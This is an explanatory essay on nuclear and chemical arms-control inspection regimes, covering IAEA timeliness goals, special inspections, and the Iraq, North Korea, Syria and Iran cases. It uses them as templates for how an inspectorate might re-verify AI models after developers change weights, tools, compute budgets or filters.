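# Routine, special and challenge inspections in arms control as templates for re-verifying AI models

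## What are routine, special and challenge inspections, and why would an AI model need checking again?

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states may hold or make, and some give inspectors the right to check compliance on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. New START, in force from 2011, let the United States and Russia inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how defectors exposed a secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran while party to the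 convention.

An inspection's findings apply to the day it takes place. Afterwards, material moves, factories switch products and missiles leave for other bases, so negotiators have to decide when inspectors may return. They can tie the return to the calendar (a periodic check) or to a change, an incident or a suspicion (an event-driven check). All three regimes with inspectors use both kinds of check.

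### Declarations, notifications and inspections

Inspectors check what they find against a state's declaration, which is its own formal account of what it holds or does. For example, a state that signs the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, must send the Agency an initial report on all the nuclear material the agreement covers. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

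A notification is a message that a state must send within a fixed time when a declared item changes, moves or first appears. New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set up a shared database of weapons and obliged each side to notify the other of changes to it. A new intercontinental missile came under the treaty when it first left the factory, so the side that built it had to report its departure. Some writers use the word more widely. *Verification and implementation*, a teaching unit from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, applies it to advance warning of missile tests and troop movements. The narrower meaning is the useful one for keeping an old finding current.

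A routine inspection follows a treaty's standing schedule or selection rule and requires no suspicion of a violation. At an ordinary power reactor, the IAEA gives a week's notice. Its inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports and verify that the fuel is in its recorded location. They may enter only the "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA agreed on beforehand.

Routine inspections can come with little or no warning. The model agreement lets the IAEA carry out part of its routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes ten of them as short-notice visits to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. These visits did not require an accusation. The EU consortium's unit pairs "routine"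 with scheduled visits and "challenge" with unscheduled ones, which is a fair first approximation, but the difference depends on whether suspicion prompted the inspection, not on how much notice was given.

"Special inspection" is the IAEA's term for an inspection that goes beyond the routine effort, the agreed locations, or both. The Agency may make one when the information it has from a state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine visits, is not adequate for it to do its job. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the Agency, argued for one in Syria in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010). He called such a visit intrusive and complained that the Agency was reluctant to use its power. A milder route to a special inspection begins with the state itself, which must report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than a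 set amount of nuclear material. The Agency may then inspect to verify that report.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one state requests because it suspects another of a violation. Suppose a member state believes that a pesticide plant across the border is making nerve agent. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives it the right to have inspectors sent to that plant, or to any other facility or location under the suspected state's control. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the border. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains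 that the OPCW's regular inspections verify declarations at declared military and industrial sites. A challenge inspection can also go to places that the state never declared.

INFCIRC/153 also provides for "ad hoc" inspections, partly to identify and verify changes since the state's initial report. The IAEA's older rules, in a 1968 document, went further and called for a new review of a nuclear facility's design before its operator made any significant modification. Nuclear inspectors have therefore for decades treated a change to something they have already examined as a possible reason to examine it again.

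### A model that passed its test

Suppose states have agreed that AI models must not give people weapons uplift, meaning added ability to build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a serious cyberattack. An inspectorate might test a model by giving it to one group of volunteers and only the open internet to another, setting both to work on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and comparing how far each group gets. It finds a negligible difference and clears the model. A month later, the developer changes the model. Re-verification means checking whether the original finding still holds after that change.

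No such treaty exists. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 essay from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari set aside whether one is politically achievable and ask what inspections it would need if states signed it. They drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, and they acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so an inspector can check whether it is present. But the same cluster of processors can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The three researchers also worry about how fast AI changes. They put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed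 since.

The first of these differences makes the second one worse. A finding of no weapons uplift means that a model, with the tools, computing time and safeguards used in the test, gave those testers no meaningful help on that date. The developer can change any part of that arrangement, whereas the substance a chemist tests has fixed properties.

### What a developer can change

A language model's abilities come mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Three common changes replace or alter the weights.

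The most drastic change is a new base model. The developer trains new weights on a huge body of text, usually with more data or computing power than before. The inspectors can reuse their test, but the old result is little evidence about the new model, even if the developer sells it under a similar name.

Further training starts from a model's existing weights. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and a scoring procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a common capabilities index, found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of "reasoning" models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. This timing does not prove cause, but it is reason enough not to exempt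 further training from checks as mere maintenance.

Fine-tuning does the same thing on a smaller scale, through a short course of training on chosen examples, such as legal contracts or laboratory protocols. It can add a specialist skill, but it can also weaken the refusals that earlier training put in place, sometimes without the developer intending it. The developer does not always control fine-tuning, either. Epoch's list of models includes several with open weights, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone with the hardware can download and fine-tune such a model, and a duty on the developer to notify changes would not apply to them.

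The remaining changes leave the weights untouched.

- **Added tools.** The developer connects the model to other software, such as a search engine, a program that runs code or a database of scientific papers. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may then be able to carry out steps of one.
- **More computation per answer.** Many current models write out intermediate working before they reply, and the developer or the user can set how long that working may run. Epoch lists Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, with no such working, with budgets of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 tokens (fragments of words), and at a maximum setting. It gives the model one index score for all of these, so the index is no guide to what the longest setting adds.
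- **Altered filters.** Separate programs screen users' requests and the model's replies and block the dangerous ones. A developer might loosen them because they keep turning away legitimate chemists. The model is exactly as capable as before, but its users can get more out of it.

An inspector who confirmed only that the weights matched those on file would miss every item on that list. An inspector could also make the opposite mistake and treat a harmless change in the weights as important. Fine-tuning a model to write better contracts, for example, changes its weights but may have no bearing on weapons. Whether the weights have changed is therefore a poor test of whether a change is material, meaning large enough that inspectors can no longer rely on the earlier finding.

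How inspectors should treat filters depends on what the treaty would be protecting against. If the concern is misuse by ordinary customers, the inspectors' finding should cover the filters, and any loosening of them would be a reason to check again. A thief who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere leaves the filters behind, so if the concern is theft, inspectors should test the model without filters from the start.

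### The model, the hardware and the company

The discussion so far has been about inspecting the model, but inspectors could also look at two other things, and proposals for AI treaties do not always distinguish among the three.

One is the computing hardware, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Hardware is physical, draws a lot of power and is hard to hide, which makes it the closest match to what arms control inspectors already know. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would monitor it through electricity use and chip exports, among other signals. This could show that a large training run was probably under way, and so warn of a new base model. It would be much less able to detect fine-tuning, which needs far less computing power, and it would not detect a developer loosening a filter. Inspectors also could not use it to determine whether the resulting model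 was dangerous.

The other is the company, where inspectors would read change logs and internal test results, interview staff, and find out who has the authority to switch a filter off. They would learn whether the developer records its changes and reports them honestly. A well-run company can still build a model that gives weapons uplift, so a clean result from inspecting the company does not replace a test of the model.

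The IAEA's model agreement has rough counterparts to checks on an AI model, its hardware and the company. Inspectors may measure the nuclear material, verify the design of the facility that holds it, and examine the operator's records. The treaty is about the material, and the other two checks help the Agency judge whether its last measurement is still accurate. For AI, the finding is about the model, and the hardware and the company would provide evidence of whether anyone has changed the model since.

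### How often models change

Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, gives one measure of how quickly the leading AI model changes. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to hold the lead between then and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to the analysis Epoch AI published on 2 July 2026. At that rate, an inspectorate that tested the leading model once a year would see one leader and miss about six.

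The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but some of those changes were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 took over from o1-mini in December 2024. Epoch AI also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that some of the gaps fall within the margin of error. Under a stricter rule, several of the leads would last moderately longer. The index measures general ability, so a new leader is not in itself evidence of weapons uplift.

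A single developer's release dates are more telling for re-verification, because they show how often one company would have had to report. Epoch's table lists five Anthropic releases in 124 days: Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Two of the gaps were only 12 days long. The New START parties refreshed their full database every six months, and all five releases would fit between two such updates.

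Scores changed unevenly across releases. Sonnet 4.6 scored about two points below the Opus model that Anthropic had released 12 days earlier, Opus 4.7 scored less than a point above that model, and Fable 5 scored nearly three points above Opus 4.8. Inspectors who fully tested every release would spend much of their time on models hardly stronger than the last one. Testing only new releases would miss other changes, because a developer can add a tool, raise the computation limit or loosen a filter without releasing anything under a new name.

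## How does the International Atomic Energy Agency decide how often to inspect?

The IAEA cannot check everything after every change, so it rations its visits. In 2025 its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the Agency's annual safeguards statement, as reported in Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news article. That averages about two per location, but inspectors may go every month to a plant that handles plutonium and at most once a year to a small store of natural uranium. The frequency depends mainly on estimates of how much material a bomb would take and how quickly a state could turn that material into one.

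### From a quantity of material to a deadline

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. These figures differ from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction, because they allow for what a bomb-maker would lose during processing.

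The second estimate is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The Agency assumes that the state already has every workshop it needs, has rehearsed with substitute metals, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material to the workshop and to assemble the bomb afterwards.

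From the conversion time the Agency derives a timeliness goal, its target for how soon it should detect a diversion of one significant quantity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
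| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the Agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The two do match for used fuel and low-enriched uranium, but not for metal, because a state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit could have finished bomb parts up to three weeks before the next one. American advisers had similar doubts before the Agency existed. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1946 report that called inspection an inadequate safeguard if governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy.

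Two of these goals apply in Iran. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Agency inspected the Bushehr power reactor on 1–3 June 2026 as part of its "regular quarterly" work there, which fits the three-month goal for used fuel. Iran also had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. At that enrichment the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, so the one-month goal applies. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors that by the end of July 2025 it was already reminding Iran that verification of the stock was overdue. The Agency still had not seen the material in November 2026.

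### The yearly stocktaking and the visits in between

About once a year, the operator of a plant measures everything it holds, and inspectors verify the result. The accounts should then balance:

*unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and other removals − closing stock*

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero at a plant that handles powders and liquids. Some material sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, and the operator has to estimate how much. Every measurement also has an error. If a plant measured 400 kg of plutonium to within 1%, the error alone could be as much as 4 kg, half a significant quantity.

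The yearly stocktaking is the main defence against slow theft. A worker who took 700 grams of plutonium a month would have 8.4 kg after a year, and a quick visit might never find the small monthly loss. The Agency calls this protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity at once, and the yearly stocktaking could reveal the loss many months too late.

Interim inspections address abrupt diversion of nuclear material. Inspectors count items, check seals and measure a sample instead of re-measuring the whole stock. They can also choose how thorough to be. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, inspectors checking fresh reactor fuel count the assemblies and measure enough of them to have a 50% chance of catching a gross defect.

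These goals set the basic inspection calendar. A plant with a one-month goal gets one stocktaking and about eleven interim visits a year, and a reactor with used fuel gets one stocktaking and about three interim visits. At a plant that holds only low-enriched uranium, the stocktaking alone can meet the one-year goal, although the Agency may visit more often for other reasons, such as to verify shipments before they leave.

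### The ceiling on inspection effort

Timeliness goals increase the number of visits, but INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, limits it. States with large civilian nuclear industries did not want inspectors disrupting production or learning commercial secrets, and the agreement has formulas that cap how much routine inspection they must accept.

The formulas use the effective kilogram, a unit that weights material by how useful it would be for a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. A fuel factory with 100 tonnes of uranium at 4% has 100,000 × 0.04², or 160 effective kilograms. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium at 60% comes to about 159.

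Paragraph 79 allows no more than one routine inspection a year at a facility whose stock or yearly throughput, whichever is greater, is five effective kilograms or less. Above that level, paragraph 80 sets the ceiling in inspector-days, each of which is up to eight hours of access for one inspector:

- **Reactors and sealed stores:** 50 inspector-days a year.
- **Other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%:** 30 × √E, where E is the number of effective kilograms. The ceiling for such a plant is never lower than 450.
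- **All remaining plants:** 100 + 0.4 × E.

A plant with 400 kg of plutonium has a ceiling of 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days a year. If three inspectors come for five days in each of eleven months, and ten inspectors spend ten days on the yearly stocktaking, they use 165 + 100 = 265 days, less than half of what the agreement permits. The fuel factory with 160 effective kilograms of low-enriched uranium has a ceiling of only 164 days.

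Because of the square root, the ceiling on inspection effort grows more slowly than the stock. A plant with 1,600 kg of plutonium, four times as much, has a ceiling only twice as high. That makes sense for tasks such as reviewing records and camera footage, which do not take four times as long in a plant four times the size. It is less reassuring for measurement, because a 1% error in the larger plant is 16 kg, and more inspector-days do not necessarily make the instruments more precise.

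The ceilings apply only to routine inspections, not special ones. The Agency also lacks the inspector time to use every ceiling in full. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Agency's inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. The two units are not identical, but using all 600 days at our plutonium plant would take the equivalent of about 4% of that total.

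### Notice, seals and cameras

Under paragraph 83, the Agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice at most other places. A state could hide a good deal in a week. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another plant in the same country during an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

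Unannounced inspections make both tricks riskier, but paragraph 84 requires the Agency to take account of the operator's work programme and, where practicable, to tell the state in which general periods to expect them. Inspections also lose their surprise when inspectors need a new visa for each trip or have to wait at the gate for an escort. The Agency treats the feasibility of short-notice random inspections as varying from state to state.

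Between visits, the Agency relies on seals and cameras, which the agreements explicitly provide for, as Mayhew and colleagues note. Inspectors attach seals to containers, doors and valves. A seal does not stop anyone from opening these, but it will break or show signs of tampering if someone does. A camera over a pond of used fuel records whether anyone has moved the fuel assemblies. Some equipment sends its data to the Agency remotely, if the state permits it.

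Seals and cameras let inspectors avoid repeating measurements. If they measured a drum of plutonium oxide in March and the seal is intact in April, the March measurement still holds and they don't need to open the drum. If the seal is broken, or the camera was off for a week, they have to measure again. This is why Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, said the first task of any return to Iran would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether anything was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If the seals were intact, the Agency could recover much of what it knew in June 2025.

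### From one rule for everyone to a plan for each state

Until the 1990s the Agency aimed for a uniform inspection schedule. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, set the frequency and intensity of checks by the type of facility and the amount and kind of material. The Agency assumed that it could not rule out hidden conversion workshops in any state, so it would treat a reactor in Canada and a similar reactor in Iran the same way.

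This was even-handed, but inspectors spent much of their time in the countries with the most declared material, such as Japan, Germany and Canada. Meanwhile, inspectors of Iraq's declared sites missed its secret weapons programme. The programme's discovery in 1991 led the Agency to look for undeclared activity as well and, in 1997, to adopt the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives it more information and, through "complementary access", entry to more places.

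If a state has both agreements in force and the Agency finds no sign of diversion or of hidden nuclear work, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It can then inspect some facilities there less than the Criteria would require. This is because the worst-case estimate of conversion time assumes that secret workshops are already built and ready. If the Agency has good evidence that there are none, a diverter would first have to build them. The rule that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes therefore accepts longer detection times in such states. According to Sada El-Balad, 75 of the 138 states with both agreements in force had the broader conclusion for 2025.

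The Agency has since extended individual planning to other states. Its analysts map the technically plausible routes by which a state could acquire one significant quantity. For example, a state might take used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared plant, and convert it to metal at a hidden site. For each step, the analysts set a target, such as the probability of detecting a diversion within a certain period. They then choose checks that would meet the target and put them into an annual plan, which the Agency can revise during the year if it learns something new.

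The change also had a practical reason. In 2018 inspectors made 3,011 field verifications at 1,314 locations, and the amount of material under safeguards had grown by 24% since 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. In 2025 they made slightly fewer verifications, at more locations. Because the number of visits is roughly fixed, the Agency has to choose where each one will be most informative. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) credit the post-1991 changes with greatly improving both effectiveness and efficiency.

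Russia and several other member states objected, most strongly in the early 2010s, that a separate plan for each state invites unequal treatment. Two countries with the same reactors could get different numbers of visits because officials in Vienna trusted one of them more, perhaps on the strength of foreign intelligence. The Agency replied that the concept gives it no new rights and imposes no new duties on states. It also says that its route analysis makes no judgement about a state's intentions, and that it may take only six factors into account:

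- the type of safeguards agreement and the Agency's latest conclusion about the state;
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical abilities;
- the quality of the state's own accounting system;
- the practicability of particular checks there, such as short-notice visits;
- the state's cooperation, including whether its reports arrive on time;
- the Agency's past experience of inspecting there.

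A closed list of factors is a good answer to the fear that the Agency could invent reasons as it went along, but it does less to limit how officials weigh those factors. Officials can check whether a report arrived on time, but they have to judge how many extra visits a late report warrants. Although the Agency consults each state about its plan, the plan is an internal document, so a government that suspects unfairness cannot easily compare its treatment with its neighbour's.

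### Modified Code 3.1 and Iran

Before the Agency can schedule inspections at a plant, it has to know that the plant exists and how it will work. Inspectors use the design to decide where to measure material and put cameras. The original rule, Code 3.1 of the technical arrangements that accompany a safeguards agreement, normally required a state to send the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A state could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant in secret without breaking the rule, and six months might be too short for the Agency to prepare.

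After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, the Agency's Board changed when states must submit design information for new facilities. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to submit the first information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises its construction, whichever comes first, and to provide more detail as the design develops. States must also tell the Agency about later changes to the plant that are relevant to safeguards.

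Iran accepted the modified code in 2003, went back to the old one in 2007, saying its parliament had not ratified the change, and applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2009, while following the old code, Iran disclosed the Fordow enrichment plant, which it had been building inside a mountain. Iran argued that it had declared the plant early under the old code's 180-day rule, but the declaration was years late under the modified code.

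Iran again stopped applying the modified code on 23 February 2021, as part of its retreat from the 2015 deal. The Agency maintains that one party cannot suspend these arrangements alone and that the code remains a legal obligation. The Agency says Iran is now the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not apply the code. Iran has announced plans for new reactors, but the Agency has received no early design information for any of them.

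A newer enrichment plant, at Isfahan, makes the dispute more urgent. Iran declared it in 2025, and inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day Israel's attacks began. In November 2026, the Agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran says that continuing threats make normal safeguards impracticable and inconsistent with its security. It has reason to be wary of disclosing the plant's location after its declared sites were bombed, but the Agency cannot set an inspection interval without knowing where the plant is.

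### What an AI schedule would have to estimate

The IAEA aims to inspect often enough to detect a violation before it can lead to a weapon. An inspectorate for AI models could use the same principle, but it would need its own time estimates.

An inspection regime for AI models would first need a counterpart to the agency's 8 kg of plutonium, a threshold for how much a model can help someone build a weapon before that help counts as significant. The threshold might be a set increase in the share of volunteers who complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task when they use the model. Without one, inspectors could not say what they were trying to detect in time.

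The counterpart to conversion time would be the time a developer would need to turn the model that inspectors cleared into one above the threshold, plus the time a user would then need to do serious harm with it. If inspectors assumed the worst about preparation, as the IAEA does, they would suppose that the user already had the laboratory, materials and accomplices, and lacked only the model's help.

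The first part would depend on the model's starting point, much as plutonium metal is closer to a bomb than natural uranium is. A model that already has the dangerous ability, with only a filter stopping customers from using it, is like the metal, because its developer could remove the filter in minutes. A much weaker model that would need months of further training is more like natural uranium, so inspectors could wait longer between inspections.

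The second part would differ by weapon. Suppose a user needed four months of laboratory work to make a pathogen but only two days to mount a cyberattack. A monthly test might expose the dangerous model while the laboratory work was still under way, although the user would keep what they had already learned from it after it was withdrawn. No feasible inspection schedule would catch the cyberattack. Inspectors would instead need to test the changed model before anyone could use it, or monitor the model continuously between visits, as a camera monitors a fuel pond.

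These estimates would also go out of date sooner than the Agency's. Nuclear conversion times depend on chemistry and metalworking, which change slowly. How long a novice needs with a model's help depends on the model, and new leading models have been arriving every few weeks. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its inspection intervals, and more cautiously than the IAEA does, because it could not rely on a yearly stocktaking to back up its quick visits. Stocktaking can detect stolen plutonium because the material is missing from the accounts, but it would not detect copied model weights because the original stays in place.

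## What happens when nuclear inspectors want to go beyond the schedule?

Routine inspections are limited to the places and the amount of effort that the state agreed to beforehand. If inspectors need more, the model safeguards agreement lets them ask for a special inspection. The IAEA has formally invoked that power only twice, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Romania itself asked for the inspection in 1992. North Korea refused one in 1993 and later tested nuclear weapons.

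### The legal test

Paragraph 73 of the IAEA's model agreement allows a special inspection when the Agency needs to verify a state's own report of a possible loss of nuclear material, or when it considers the information it has inadequate. Inspectors don't have to show that the state has broken the agreement.

Under paragraph 77, the Agency and the state must then consult at once. The Agency may get the extra access "in agreement with the State", so inspectors cannot simply turn up. If they disagree, the state can put its case to the Board of Governors, the 35-country body that oversees the Agency, and either side can take the dispute to arbitration. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The agreement sets no deadline for the ruling, so a state with something to hide could use arbitration to gain time.

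Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to take it without delay, even during a dispute. If the state still refuses, the Board can find under paragraph 19 that the Agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion. The Board must consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and give the state a reasonable chance to offer more. It may then report the state to the UN Security Council, and the Agency's Statute also allows it to cut off technical help or suspend the state's rights as a member. The state cannot take a paragraph 19 finding to arbitration.

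The Board does not need proof of diversion at this stage either, because its finding is about what the Agency cannot verify. But only the Security Council can impose binding measures such as sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

### Iraq: a power that nobody used

The Agency had inspected the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad for years before the 1991 Gulf War, but its inspectors had seen only two reactors, a small store and a small fuel laboratory. According to the Washington Institute, Dimitri Perricos, who led the Agency's team in Iraq after the war, found that the site was far larger and included a research area that safeguards inspectors had never entered. The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete.

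The Security Council imposed the 1991 visits, which were not special inspections, as a condition of the ceasefire. It gave inspectors much wider powers than the Agency normally has, but Iraqi officials still kept a team out of some sites that June, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992).

Paragraph 73 was about twenty years old by then, so in principle the Agency could have asked to see the rest of Tuwaitha. But it had little information suggesting that it should, and its culture discouraged inspectors from looking for any. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, Leslie Thorne, a veteran British inspector, said that if he had hinted before the war at getting information from an intelligence agency, "my neck would have been wrung". In December 1991 Hans Blix, then the Agency's director general, proposed that it start using special inspections and set up an office to compile information.

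### Romania and North Korea

Romania's new government asked for a special inspection in 1992 to clear up discrepancies from the rule of Nicolae Ceaușescu, whom Romanians had overthrown in 1989. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) describes the request as a way to build confidence that the country had abandoned his nuclear weapons programme. The request carried little risk for the new government, since any violation would have been the old regime's.

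North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect the same year. In its initial report, North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples to test this claim.

Inspectors could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount present shows roughly when the separation took place. The results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said came from the same work. There was probably more plutonium, but the samples could not show whether it came to grams or kilograms.

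The waste might have settled the question. American intelligence identified two buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex where North Korea might be storing it, and Time reported that North Korea had broken earlier promises and barred inspectors from both. In February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection, and the Board supported him. North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged the country to cooperate but imposed no penalty.

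North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but the inspection never took place. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor before inspectors could select rods to measure, which destroyed much of the physical evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. A deal with the United States later that year froze the plant and postponed the question of past plutonium. North Korea expelled the Agency's inspectors at the end of 2002, let them return in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown of the plant, and expelled them again in April 2009.

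The inspectors had detected a false declaration from a few samples, and the Board had followed the procedure to its end. The procedure failed because the consequences of refusing were mild and North Korea was willing to accept them.

### Syria: a power that the Agency chose not to use

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the United States later identified as a nearly finished reactor. Syria cleared the site and let inspectors visit it once, in June 2008. They found traces of undeclared uranium. Syria refused their requests to return or to visit three other locations.

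This seems to meet the test in paragraph 73 easily. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2009 that Syria could stall the inquiry for good by denying access. It argued that a special inspection would make the Agency's requests legally binding, though strictly they would bind Syria only once the Board had backed them. Heinonen made a similar case the following year. Herman Nackaerts, then head of inspections, called the special inspection "a normal tool" and said that the Agency wanted to "lower the threshold" for using it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more ‘special inspections’* (2010).

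The IAEA never asked for a special inspection in Syria. In June 2011 its Board nevertheless found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

### Why the Agency so rarely asks

Some of the reluctance comes from the Board. When it reviewed the power after the discoveries in Iraq, it decided that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only". Heinonen complained in his Belfer Center article that some people took this to mean a good theoretical option that nobody need ever use. The wording also makes each request more serious, because if the Agency asks only once in twenty years, everyone will take the request as an accusation, even though paragraph 73 does not require the Agency to accuse anyone.

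The crisis in North Korea showed the risk of requesting access beyond routine inspections. If a state refuses, the director general has to go to the Board, and if the Board does nothing effective, other governments learn that they can refuse without serious consequences. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the crisis left the International Atomic Energy Agency hesitant to seek such access elsewhere, even in cases that warranted it.

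The Agency also depends on governments for evidence about places it has never seen, and they may share it late or not at all. After the raid on Syria, Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, complained that countries with information about a secret programme should bring it to the Agency. No country did so until the building had been destroyed. A special inspection would have been most useful before the bombing, but the Agency had no grounds to request one at that point.

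There is a reasonable case for restraint, because inspectors need a state's cooperation for visas, escorts and thousands of ordinary visits, and the Board can report a state to the Security Council without a special inspection, as its 2011 vote shows. But inspectors can't learn what is inside a building from such a report.

### Complementary access

The optional Additional Protocol gives inspectors a milder way to see more. They can ask for complementary access to places such as a uranium mine, a closed reactor or a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. They can use this access to look for signs of undeclared nuclear material or to resolve a question about what the state has declared.

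Inspectors who want to go beyond the schedule normally have to give 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site for a routine inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice. An inspector verifying fuel at a research reactor in the morning could be wiping surfaces for uranium traces in the building next door by lunchtime. The Agency has to give its reasons in writing. If the reason is an apparent inconsistency, it normally has to let the state explain first. The state may also insist on managed access, which lets it protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

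| | Special inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement | Only states that apply the Additional Protocol |
| Grounds | A special report, or inadequate information | A selective check for undeclared material, or a question about a declaration |
| Notice | As soon as possible after the two sides consult | 24 hours, or two hours during a visit to the same site |
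| Use | Invoked twice, in 1992 and 1993 | 140 times between July 2021 and June 2022 |

The figure of 140 comes from Hiroshima for Peace, a website run by Hiroshima Prefecture. In the same twelve months the Agency made 2,262 inspections and 676 checks of facility designs, so complementary access visits made up about 5% of the total, or one every two or three days.

The totals are consistent with the idea that inspectors will use a modest power that implies no accusation and leave a graver one unused, but they don't prove it, because the two powers apply to different states. Complementary access is available only where a government has accepted the Additional Protocol, and many of those governments have nothing to hide. North Korea and Assad's Syria never accepted it. Romania's case shows that a special inspection can go smoothly if the state wants it.

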